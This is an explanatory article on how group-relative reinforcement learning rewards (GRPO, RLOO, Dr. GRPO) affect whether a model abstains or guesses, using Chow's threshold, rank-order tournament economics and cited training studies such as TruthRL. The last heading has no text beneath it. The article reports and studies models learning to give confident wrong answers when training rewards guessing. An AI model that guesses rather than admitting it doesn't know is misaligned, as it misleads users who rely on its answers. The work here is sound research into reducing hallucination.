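# When rewards that compare a model's answers with each other teach it to guess instead of saying "I don't know"

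## How answers are compared in groups, and when "I don't know" should pay

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers have used it heavily for mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Several popular algorithms draw a handful of answers to the same question from the model and rate each one by how much better or worse it scored than the group, rather than by its score alone.

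That works well when the model has a fair chance of finding the answer. It is less clearly a good idea when the model often lacks the fact and the most useful response would be "I don't know". A confident false answer (a "hallucination") can do harm that abstaining does not. A designer can set the points so that abstaining scores better on average than guessing whenever the chance of being right is too low. But the algorithm compares answers within the group before it updates the model, and this comparison may change which response is favored. Finding out requires following the points through each step of the algorithm.

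### One question, four answers

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so it can give different responses to the same question. Usually, a grader scores the complete response with one number, the reward. The training algorithm then converts the reward into an advantage, a positive or negative number that determines whether training makes that response more or less likely, and how strongly.

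In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) define the true advantage of an action as the expected gain in reward over what the model would normally do. To calculate it, an algorithm needs an estimate of the model's normal reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second model to predict that reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this extra computation by using the average reward of a group of sampled answers.

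Suppose a question asks for an obscure person's birthday, and the grader gives 1 point for the correct date, subtracts 3 for a wrong one, and gives 0 for "I don't know". A response that gives a date is an attempt, and one that declines is an abstention. One round of GRPO with a group size G of 4 works as follows.

1. Sample. The model responds four times. One response gives 12 May, one gives 3 July, and two are abstentions.
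2. Grade. The birthday is 12 May, so the rewards are 1, −3, 0 and 0.
3. Centre. The group's average is −0.5. Subtracting it from each reward leaves 1.5, −2.5, 0.5 and 0.5.
4. Divide by the spread. The standard deviation of the four rewards is 1.5, so the advantages come out at 1, −1.67, 0.33 and 0.33. (A tiny constant added to the divisor prevents division by zero.)
5. Update. The algorithm shifts the model's parameters to make the 12 May response more likely, the 3 July response a good deal less likely, and the abstentions slightly more likely.

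Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so training encourages or discourages the response as a whole. Like PPO, GRPO limits how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability, and many set-ups also penalize drifting away from the starting model, but neither affects how the advantages are calculated.

Whether training encourages "I don't know" depends on the other answers in the group. The grader gave the two abstentions zero, but training still makes them more likely because the group's average was below zero. If a second correct date replaced the wrong one, the average would rise to 0.5. The same abstentions would then come out at −1, and training would make them less likely.

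Two methods closely related to GRPO don't divide by the spread. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts from each reward the average reward of the *other* answers in the group, which gives the centred rewards multiplied by G/(G − 1), here 4/3. Dr. GRPO, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps GRPO's centring but also removes an adjustment for length that they found pushes models towards longer outputs.

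| Response | Reward | Dr. GRPO (centred only) | RLOO | Standard GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May (correct) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 July (wrong) | −3 | −2.5 | −3.33 | −1.67 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Within this one group, the three columns differ only in scale. The choice of method still matters, because the first two methods each use a fixed scaling factor for every group of four, while the divisor in standard GRPO changes from group to group. Bereket and Leskovec count the division as a source of bias for that reason.

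### Reading the break-even point off the reward

The scoring in the example belongs to a family with a single dial. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −λ, and an abstention earns 0, where λ (lambda) is the error penalty. Let q be the probability that an attempt at a given question is correct; many papers write p for it. An attempt then earns, on average,

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−λ) = q(1 + λ) − λ.

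An abstention earns 0 for certain. Attempting therefore pays more exactly when q(1 + λ) exceeds λ, that is, when

q > t\* = λ/(1 + λ).

C. K. Chow worked out this rule in 1970 for recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it, and Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, still call t\* Chow's threshold. The penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 give round numbers:

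| Error penalty λ | Break-even t\* | Average reward of an attempt at q = 0.6 | at q = 0.8 | at q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer when the penalty is 3 but abstain when it is 9. Errors in estimating q also matter more as the penalty rises, because the average reward for answering changes by 1 + λ for each unit of q. At λ = 9 and q = 0.8, answering scores one point less on average than abstaining.

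To go the other way, from the threshold a designer wants to the penalty that produces it, the formula is λ = t/(1 − t). (Anyone checking this against the 2025 preprint of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, will find a threshold of 0.75 paired with a penalty of 2. That is a slip. Their own formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 goes with a threshold of two thirds.)

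Real training rewards often use other numbers, and some reward abstaining instead of penalizing errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general formula for the break-even point, which is the reward for abstaining minus the reward for a wrong answer, divided by the reward for a correct answer minus the reward for a wrong one. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0, the break-even point is 0.75, the same as with a penalty of 3. Adding a constant to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, does not change the break-even point.

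The right λ can't be calculated. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. They also note that OpenAI's published model specification only ranks the outcomes, from best to worst: a correct answer, no answer, a wrong answer. Every λ above zero fits that ranking, so the specification is compatible with a model that answers at 5% confidence and with one that stays silent at 95%.

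A model also doesn't necessarily learn the behavior that earns the most reward. Chow's rule describes an agent that knows q and picks the better option. Training instead raises or lowers the probabilities of responses the model has already produced, so it can't reinforce abstention in a model that never says "I don't know". Che and colleagues build their paper on this difference between a rational agent and a learner that follows gradients. The effective threshold is the q at which training actually switches from rewarding abstention to rewarding attempts. A designer who picks λ = 3 wants this threshold to be 0.75, but it may turn out to be different.

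### With no penalty, guessing always pays

Setting λ = 0 gives the common right-or-wrong reward. The break-even point is then zero, so any guess with some chance of being right, even one in a thousand, beats abstaining. No comparison of answers within the group can fix this.

The reason is an elementary derivation, not a published theorem. With the other answers in the group held fixed, an abstention and a wrong guess both earn a reward of 0, so everything the algorithm computes from the group's rewards is the same in either case. A correct guess earns 1, and GRPO, RLOO and Dr. GRPO all assign it a strictly higher advantage than the abstention would have had. A guess therefore never does worse than "I don't know", and it does better whenever it is correct, which happens with probability q. The two tie when q is exactly zero. Adding a bonus for abstaining amounts to choosing a λ above zero.

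So if wrong answers and abstentions get the same reward, the check can end at its first step, because the set-up rewards guessing whichever algorithm is used.

Kalai and colleagues made this incentive central to their 2025 explanation of why language models still hallucinate despite so much effort to stop it. They compare models to students sitting an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank. A student who wants marks fills in every blank, and so does a model tuned for such tests. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer, because an abstention always scores zero while at least one possible answer has some chance of scoring. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

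The *Nature* paper shows the effect of the incentive on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini did better. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit, it almost never abstained, its accuracy rose to 21.8%, and its errors rose to 76.7%.

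Subtracting one run's results from the other's gives a rough estimate of how accurate GPT-5-mini's withheld guesses would have been. They added 5.8 points of correct answers and 55.9 points of errors, so about 9% of them were right. These guesses raise a right-or-wrong score by 5.8 points, but with λ = 1 they lower the score by about 50.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple fix with four stronger models, having each answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the score under a penalty of 1 from 0.43 to 0.52. Accuracy also fell and the penalized score rose for the other three models, so a team that reported only accuracy would have rejected the fix.

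Telling the models the penalty was not enough either. When the prompts described scoring equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models, without the cure, scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. The tests used default settings with no tuning, so these scores may not be the best the models can achieve. Still, the result suggests that a model needs more than a sentence in the prompt to act on Chow's rule, which is one reason to build the penalty into training.

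The argument so far is about tests and selecting models by their test scores. It also applies to training, because a right-or-wrong reward scores answers the same way as a right-or-wrong benchmark. Santosh Vempala, one of the four authors, applied it to training in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, where he recommended that the later stages of training penalize errors more than "I don't know".

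There is less direct evidence from training. Ravikumar cites work by Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, though they compared only two pairs of models. He also cites Yin and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on school mathematics, without tools, made models more likely to call tools that were unavailable. Ravikumar blames a reward that gives no credit for declining. That is plausible, but the reward cannot be the only cause, because Yin and colleagues saw the same effect when they just switched reasoning on through the prompt. He also concedes that developers have improved abstention through other training for honesty without changes to the benchmarks.

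### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, runs a benchmark of factual recall called AA-Omniscience. The current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers, as opposed to abstentions, among the questions a model fails to answer correctly.

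The leading models differ widely on this rate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm's late-October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

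The benchmark's headline score rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and leaves refusals unpunished, and Ravikumar identifies it as the λ = 1 case of Chow's rule. On one autumn version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 48. Combining those scores with the October hallucination rates gives a rough breakdown of each model's answers:

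| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 65 | 48 |

The percentages are back-calculated and rounded. Opus gets more questions right, so it would win under right-or-wrong marking, but a penalty of 1 is enough to reverse the order.

This kind of score is new. When Jackson and colleagues introduced the AA-Omniscience benchmark in 2025, only three of thirty-six models scored above zero, according to Ravikumar. The firm's overall ranking of models now gives 10% weight to accuracy on the benchmark and 5% to avoiding hallucination, so at least one prominent leaderboard no longer scores models on accuracy alone.

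We can't tell from these figures which training method caused the differences. The models come from different companies and differ in what they know, the data they learned from and the effort settings the firm used. The questions that a more knowledgeable model can't answer are also different, and probably harder. Nor can we infer a model's effective threshold from its hallucination rate, since Astra's 59% doesn't measure how likely each guess was to be right when Astra made it. The figures do show that leading models still vary widely in how readily they guess.

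### Answers as contestants

A group of sampled answers looks much like a contest in which the answers are contestants and the advantages are prizes. Abstaining is the safe choice because it always scores 0, while guessing is risky because it scores either 1 or −λ. Economists study similar contests called rank-order tournaments, where prizes depend only on the order of finish and a contestant who is behind can have good reason to gamble. If the likeness holds, a designer could set λ = 3, expect the model to attempt questions above q = 0.75, and get a model that switches from abstaining to guessing at a different q.

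It may not hold, because the contestants are four samples from one model. They have no separate interests, and training changes the model that produces all of them. GRPO also doesn't base advantages on rank. In the birthday example, the wrong date scored far below the other answers, and its advantage reflected the size of that gap.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's spread. If every group had the same average and spread, this would leave t\* unchanged, because adding a constant to every reward or dividing every reward by a positive constant doesn't move it. But the average and spread depend on which answers the group contains, including the one whose advantage GRPO is computing. GRPO therefore uses different averages and spreads for a correct guess and a wrong one, which could make the effective threshold differ from t\*.

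## Who takes risks in contests decided by rank

Firms often find it easier to see which of two people did better than to measure how much each produced. Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, worked out what happens when a firm pays by rank alone. Their working paper became a journal article in 1981, and much of the later work on tournaments starts from it. One of their examples is a vice-president whose salary triples on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills do not. They explain the president's salary as a prize that makes people in junior positions work harder.

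### Effort plus luck

In the simplest version, two workers compete for two fixed prizes, a large one, W₁, for the winner and a smaller one, W₂, for the loser. Each worker chooses a level of effort (or skill) in advance, at a cost, and their output is that level plus luck. Whoever produces more wins, and the margin doesn't matter.

In equilibrium both workers choose the same effort, so a little extra tips the result only if they were nearly level on luck. Let g(0) be the probability density of the difference in their luck at zero, which measures how often that happens. Each worker adds effort until

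(W₁ − W₂) × g(0) = the cost of one more unit of effort.

Effort therefore depends on the gap between the prizes rather than their size, and on how much luck is involved. If each worker's luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, g(0) is about 0.28. Doubling the standard deviation halves g(0), so the firm must double the gap to get the same effort. Luck that affects both workers equally doesn't change effort, because it cancels when the firm compares them.

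Lazear and Rosen proved that when firms compete for workers, and workers care only about their average income, prizes for rank produce the same effort as paying for each unit of output. But workers in their model can only raise or lower their average output. They left the case where workers can also change the variance of their output "for some other occasion". A model's choice between abstaining and guessing falls under that case.

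### When a gamble beats a safe score

Suppose four contestants can each take a certain 50 points or toss a coin for 40 or 60. Both options are worth 50 on average. The highest scores win the prizes, and lots decide any ties. One contestant's chance of winning a prize is then as follows:

| Number of prizes | Take 50, others take 50 | Toss, others take 50 | Take 50, others toss | Toss, others toss |
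|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 87.5% | 75% |

Whatever the others do, tossing the coin is better with one prize, taking the 50 is better with three, and the choice makes no difference with two. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, established the general rule that a riskier performance is better when fewer than half the contestants win, and a less risky one is better when more than half do. They found a similar rule for correlation, that it helps to do something different from everyone else when there are few winners and to do the same as others when there are many.

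Whether a contestant should take a risk also depends on their position. Suppose the only rival has already finished with 55. Taking the 50 loses for certain, while tossing the coin wins half the time. If the rival finished with 45, taking the 50 wins for certain, and tossing the coin still wins only half the time. Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, concluded that a contestant should maximize variability in a weak position and minimize it in a strong one. A weak position can come from low ability, a handicap or a poor earlier round. In some contests, a contestant who is neither very weak nor very strong does best with an intermediate amount of variability.

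Someone who is behind may even accept a gamble that loses points on average. Against a rival with 55 points, a coin toss for 20 or 60 wins half the time, although it averages 10 points less than the safe option.

Pure rank prizes would also make the size of a penalty for wrong answers irrelevant. Suppose a training method gave one prize to the best of four sampled answers, broke ties at random, and the other three answers were abstentions. A fourth abstention would win a quarter of the time. An attempt would win whenever it was correct, so attempting would be the better choice if its probability of being correct, q, exceeded 0.25. With three prizes, the break-even point would be 0.75. The number of prizes changes the break-even point, but the error penalty λ does not, because a wrong answer finishes last whether it loses 1 point or 9. This is an elementary calculation, not a published result.

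None of this requires contestants to see their rivals' scores. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (Nutz and Zhang, 2021) analyzes a model in which each contestant sees only their own randomly moving score and decides when to stop. A contestant whose score reaches zero is out. More unequal prizes spread the final scores more widely. Suppose four contestants start with 100 points each, and their scores drift neither up nor down. If only the best one wins a prize, the paper's formulas give a median final score of 50, and about 29% of contestants finish with fewer than 10 points. If everyone except the last wins an equal prize, the median is about 117, and under 3% finish with fewer than 10 points. The average final score is 100 in both cases.

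Gambling lowers the average score if scores tend to drift downwards. But Nutz and Zhang found that giving the whole prize to the winner is always best for an organizer who cares only about the top performance. Economists disagree about how gambling affects effort. In a 2002 model, Hvide found that contestants who can add risk without giving anything up take a lot of it and make little effort. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, let contestants choose both their effort and the distribution of their luck, and found that a single prize for the winner draws the most effort for many cost functions.

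### Protecting a lead and copying a gamble

The advice to play safe when ahead does not always hold when there are several rivals. In *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024) modeled fund managers who choose their level of risk at the start of the year and again after seeing the mid-year ranking. The manager with the highest return at the end of the year wins the whole prize. With two managers, the one who is ahead at mid-year always takes no risk in the second half, and the one who is behind takes the maximum.

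With three or more managers, everyone starts at maximum risk and the trailing managers stay there. The leader has to beat the luckiest of several gamblers, so a narrow lead isn't worth protecting. Chen and colleagues proved that the leader should play safe if the lead exceeds both the most likely value and the median of the best rival's result. If the rivals are level with each other and their final returns have a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is a lead of about 0.55 for two rivals and 0.82 for three. A leader below the threshold may do better to keep gambling.

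A leading manager can also protect a lead by taking the same gamble as the trailing one. If both buy the same shares, their returns rise and fall together and the gap between them stays the same. Trailing managers in Chen and colleagues' model therefore avoid bets on the whole market and look for risks of their own.

In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) modeled two contestants who simultaneously choose between a safe and a risky strategy, allowing for any degree of correlation between the two risky outcomes. They showed that the choice depends crucially on this correlation and on the size of any lead. Participants in their laboratory experiment mostly behaved as the model predicted.

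A simplified calculation, separate from their model, shows who gambles. Say that a gamble adds a normally distributed amount with an average of zero, and that the leader is ahead by one standard deviation of that amount. The leader's chances of winning are:

| Correlation between the gambles | Neither gambles | Only one gambles | Both gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 84% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 84% | 99% |

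At zero correlation, the trailer should gamble whatever the leader does, and the leader should play safe. At a correlation of 0.9, the leader does best by matching the trailer's choice, while the trailer does best by doing the opposite, so any predictable choice would give one of them a reason to switch. In equilibrium both choose at random, each gambling 52% of the time, or 64% if the lead is half as large. Only the trailer gambles when the correlation is below 0.5, but above that both gamble at least some of the time.

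### Fund managers, soccer teams and students

Investors put new money mainly into the funds at the top of the annual rankings, and managers earn fees on the money they manage, so each year resembles a contest with few winners. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, compared 334 growth-oriented mutual funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year tended to increase their volatility later in the year more than funds that were winning. The effect became stronger as the industry grew and investors paid more attention to performance, which fits the tournament explanation.

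The difference between losers and winners disappeared when Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, measured volatility from daily returns instead of monthly ones. He traced the earlier result to a bias in the monthly estimates, which arises because a fund's returns on different days are correlated.

Chen and colleagues also used daily returns, for 58,419 fund-years between 1999 and 2022. Compared with funds in the middle, the leading funds cut their annualized volatility by 0.421% in the second half of the year, and the trailing funds cut theirs by 0.337%. So the trailing funds took slightly more risk relative to the leaders, as Brown and colleagues had found, but only because the leaders had cut back further. The size of the lead mattered, as the model predicted. A fund 10% ahead of the 80th-percentile fund reduced its volatility by 6.31%.

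Chen and colleagues' model doesn't explain why the trailing funds became more cautious, but they suggest that managers with poor results worry about losing their jobs. If so, the managers are in two contests, one to be among the few at the top and one to avoid being among the few at the bottom. The rule about the share of winners favors risk in the first and caution in the second. The fund data give much more support to the prediction that leaders protect large leads than to the prediction that trailers gamble.

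Field evidence from sport is also hard to interpret. A team that is behind may gamble because it has nothing to lose, but a team that is ahead may try harder because the final prize is within reach, and either could change the result. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2013), in *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, used two-game professional soccer ties to separate these effects, since the order of the games is decided by chance. Without such randomness, the effect of being behind is hard to isolate, because teams and fund managers who are behind also tend to be weaker, and weakness itself may change how they behave.

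Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by assigning prize schemes at random. Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016), in *Risk-taking in tournaments*, tested the rule about the share of winners and found that people do take more risk when fewer can win. Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016), in *Grind or Gamble?*, had people compete in threes for a total of 360 Danish crowns. Contestants could pay to raise their average score, to widen the spread of their scores, or both. When one winner took all the money, they spent substantial amounts on spread, which did not raise their average. When the top two shared the money, contestants spent little on spread and still made a relatively high effort. The differences between prize schemes were smaller than theory predicted, and people tended to stick with their earlier choices.

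The contestants who made the most effort also bought the most spread. Andersson and colleagues warn organizers that excluding the gamblers could also exclude the most productive people.

Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2016), in *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes*, came closest to the problem of when to answer. They showed 400 students sets of 15 face-down cards, each red or green, and asked which color was in the majority. A student could turn over between 5 and 15 cards before guessing, but only 100 cards in each round. Turning over fewer cards per set allowed more guesses, with less evidence for each. The score was the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, so a wrong answer had a penalty of 1, but the students couldn't abstain.

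Half of the treatments paid $1.50 per point. The other half paid by rank in a group of five, with $2.50 per point for the best student, $1.50 for the middle three and $0.50 for the worst. After the first round, some students also learned their groupmates' scores, strategies or both. Brookins and colleagues counted guesses in the second round and found an average of between 11 and 14 in each treatment.

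Students on relative pay made 1.15 fewer guesses than those on fixed pay when they knew nothing about their peers, and about one more when they had information about their peers. The increase was statistically significant at the 5% level, but the decrease was significant only at the 10% level and rests on two groups of 45 students. Averaged over all the treatments, relative pay had no robust effect. In the treatments that showed only scores, students on relative pay took more risk the further they were behind the best in their group. They also took more risk the further they were ahead of the worst, which doesn't fit the advice to play safe from a strong position.

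Perfectly rational students who cared only about average earnings would have turned over only five cards under either pay scheme. The actual students were far from perfectly rational, and guessed against the color they had seen more of about a fifth of the time. The results therefore probably reflect how people react to seeing others' scores more than careful calculation about prizes.

### Where the likeness to sampled answers ends

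A model writes each sampled answer without seeing the others in its group, so it can't respond to its current rank as a fund manager can in the middle of the year. Results that depend on a mid-year ranking, such as protecting a lead, therefore have no direct counterpart. But how an abstention ranks on average still depends on the kind of question. It will usually score less than the rest of its group if the model usually scores well above zero on that kind of question, and more if the model usually loses points. The model does see the question, so training can produce different habits for different kinds of question.

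In the experiment by Brookins and colleagues, relative pay raised risk-taking only among students who could see their peers. Information about peers seems to have changed how the students responded to their incentives. Nutz and Zhang's contestants can't see their rivals, but they still gamble because the prizes reward it. The experiment offers little reassurance about training, which doesn't depend on a contestant responding to incentives. If guesses tend to get positive advantages, the model learns to guess without any plan to win.

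The closest human parallel is how people learned in the experiment by Schedlinsky and colleagues. Participants reduced their excessive risk-taking over time, apparently through trial and error rather than by understanding the contest, but they still took too much risk at the end.

In the economic models, each contestant also takes the rivals' choices as given, whereas a training update that makes guessing more likely does so for all the competing answers in the next round. In the contest with one prize for four answers, attempting was the better choice above q = 0.25 when the other three were abstentions. If the other three are independent attempts with the same chance of being right, an abstention wins only when all of them are wrong, and the break-even point rises to about 0.37.

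An attempt is also either right or wrong, whereas Chen and colleagues' proofs assume luck with a smooth, symmetric distribution and a single peak. This difference can reverse the advice. Suppose a leader has 55 points, a trailer has 50, and each can toss a separate coin to gain or lose 10. If the trailer tosses, the leader wins half the time by staying at 55 and three quarters of the time by tossing too.

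The size of the error penalty still matters under GRPO, because the training signal depends on the gaps between rewards and not only on their order. In the birthday example, raising the penalty from 3 to 9 would lower the wrong date's centred reward from −2.5 to −7, even though that answer ranks last either way.

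## Check what subtracting the group's average does

In any one group, subtracting the average reward can make "I don't know" more or less likely for reasons that have little to do with q. Over many groups these effects average out, and the break-even point stays exactly where the designer set it.

### The average advantage of an attempt

Let m = q − λ(1 − q) be the average reward of an attempt, which is positive when q is above t\* and negative below it. Now take a group of G responses with k attempts and G − k abstentions. On average the attempts earn km between them and the abstentions earn nothing, so the expected group average is km/G. Subtracting it gives the expected advantages:

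- an attempt gets m − km/G = (G − k)m/G
- an abstention gets 0 − km/G = −km/G

The mix of attempts and abstentions affects the size of both numbers, but their signs depend only on m, and so only on whether q exceeds t\*. With λ = 3, a group of two attempts and two abstentions gives:

| q | m | Expected advantage of an attempt | Expected advantage of an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
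| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) derives the same formulas for a wider family of rewards and allows the number of attempts to vary from group to group. If the model attempts a question with probability h, the attempts in a group receive a total advantage of (G − 1)h(1 − h)m on average. The factor h(1 − h) affects how fast the model learns, but not in which direction. In groups of eight, this total is about 25 times smaller when the model attempts a question 1% of the time than when it attempts it half the time. Training therefore does very little to move a model that almost always abstains back towards answering, even if answering would earn more reward.

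### Why luck within a group averages out

An abstention always earns 0, so its centred reward is just the group's average with the sign reversed. It looks good when its groupmates did badly and bad when they did well. With λ = 3, two attempts and two abstentions, there are three possible outcomes:

| The two attempts | Group average | Advantage of each abstention | Probability at q = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
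| Both right | 0.5 | −0.5 | 56.25% |
| One right, one wrong | −0.5 | 0.5 | 37.5% |
| Both wrong | −1.5 | 1.5 | 6.25% |

This is why centring looks like a tournament. *CoRPO* (2025) describes GRPO as measuring answers against sampled peers rather than by absolute correctness. That is accurate for a single group. Across groups, however, the abstentions' advantages average exactly zero at q = 0.75, as they should, because that is the break-even point for this penalty.

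A contest that recorded only who finished above the average would give a different result. The abstentions would lose in 56% of the groups and win in 44%, so the contest would favor attempts at a point where the designer is indifferent. Centring also counts the margins. Groups in which both attempts fail are rare, but they reward abstaining three times as strongly as groups with two right answers discourage it. (These are elementary calculations, not published results.)

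More generally, an answer's advantage is (G − 1)/G times its own reward, minus 1/G times the total reward of the other answers. The model writes each answer without seeing the others, so their total reward is the same on average whether this answer is an attempt or an abstention. Replacing an abstention with an attempt therefore changes the expected advantage by (G − 1)m/G, whatever rewards the other answers receive.

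Contestants rewarded by rank can gain from a gamble that loses points on average. If a rival has 55 points, for example, a safe 50 is sure to lose, while tossing a coin for 20 or 60 gives an even chance of winning. Subtracting the group's average doesn't reward this gamble. In a group of two, the safe 50 gets an advantage of −2.5, while the toss gets −17.5 or 2.5, which averages −7.5. The toss scores 10 points less than the safe choice on average, and subtracting the group's average halves that difference but doesn't reverse it. Being behind gives no reason to gamble under this method, because each extra point counts the same.

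Han and Hu (2026) explain in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that an algorithm can subtract any number from an answer's reward without changing the expected update, as long as that number doesn't depend on the answer. This is because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so encouraging every answer equally has no effect on average.

The group's average depends on the answer, since it includes that answer's reward. But the update is (G − 1)/G times that of RLOO, which leaves that reward out, and developers can offset the difference by changing the learning rate. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) proves that the same factor applies even when all the attempts in a group face the same random events.

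The result is exact only if the model being trained also wrote the answers. In practice, one program often generates the answers while another updates the model, and the two may use slightly different versions of the model. Developers correct for the mismatch by weighting the answers, and usually limit the weights to keep training stable. Han and Hu show that once an algorithm limits the weights, adding a constant to every reward can change the expected update. If the algorithm weights each token separately, subtracting the group's average generally leaves some bias. The break-even point in a real run may therefore differ somewhat from t\*.

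### Training with a penalty for errors

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained models with a penalty of 1, which puts the break-even point at 0.5. They compared this with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which is equivalent to λ = 0 because errors and abstentions score the same. Under the second reward, the models soon almost never abstained.

Wei and colleagues examined what drove abstention under the first reward by sorting the groups that contained abstentions into two kinds. In groups with only abstentions and wrong answers, the share of abstentions rose over training. In groups that also had at least one right answer, it fell. They say that groups with a right answer penalize abstention, but this is not always true. If one answer is right, two are wrong and one is an abstention, the average reward is −0.25 and the abstention gets a positive advantage.

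They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages to consult, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. For Llama 3.1 8B with access to documents, the average results across the four sets were:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| Penalty of 1 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |

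The penalty reduced errors far more than it reduced correct answers. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost none of the trained models could answer, the model trained with the penalty abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest. Some of the others, including the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward, were wrong nearly every time. When the models answered without documents, errors again fell sharply, but both main models also gave fewer correct answers than before training, by about 1 percentage point for Llama and 4 for Qwen2.5 7B.

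Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, while keeping the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first five columns below give the settings and the results on CRAG with documents, and the last two give the scores those results imply.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even t\* | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
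| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that zero is the best reward for abstaining. But they scored the models with a penalty of 1, which favours the model trained for a break-even point of 0.5. With a penalty of 3, the model trained for 0.75 scores highest. The abstention rate changes in the direction the designer would expect, but these runs can't show whether centring leaves t\* unchanged, because the method uses standard GRPO, which also divides by the spread.

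He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, still subtracted the group's average but dropped the division. They put a target accuracy in the prompt and set the penalty to match it, so a single model had to learn many break-even points. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which a 4-billion-parameter model abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 0.9 target.

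An earlier method, which trained on varying targets but divided by the spread, produced almost the same behavior at every target. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of that division, because He and colleagues also shrank the rewards for high targets as training went on. Every reward in a group shrank by the same factor, so the break-even point didn't move, but the change may have made training more stable.

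### Where the threshold falls in practice

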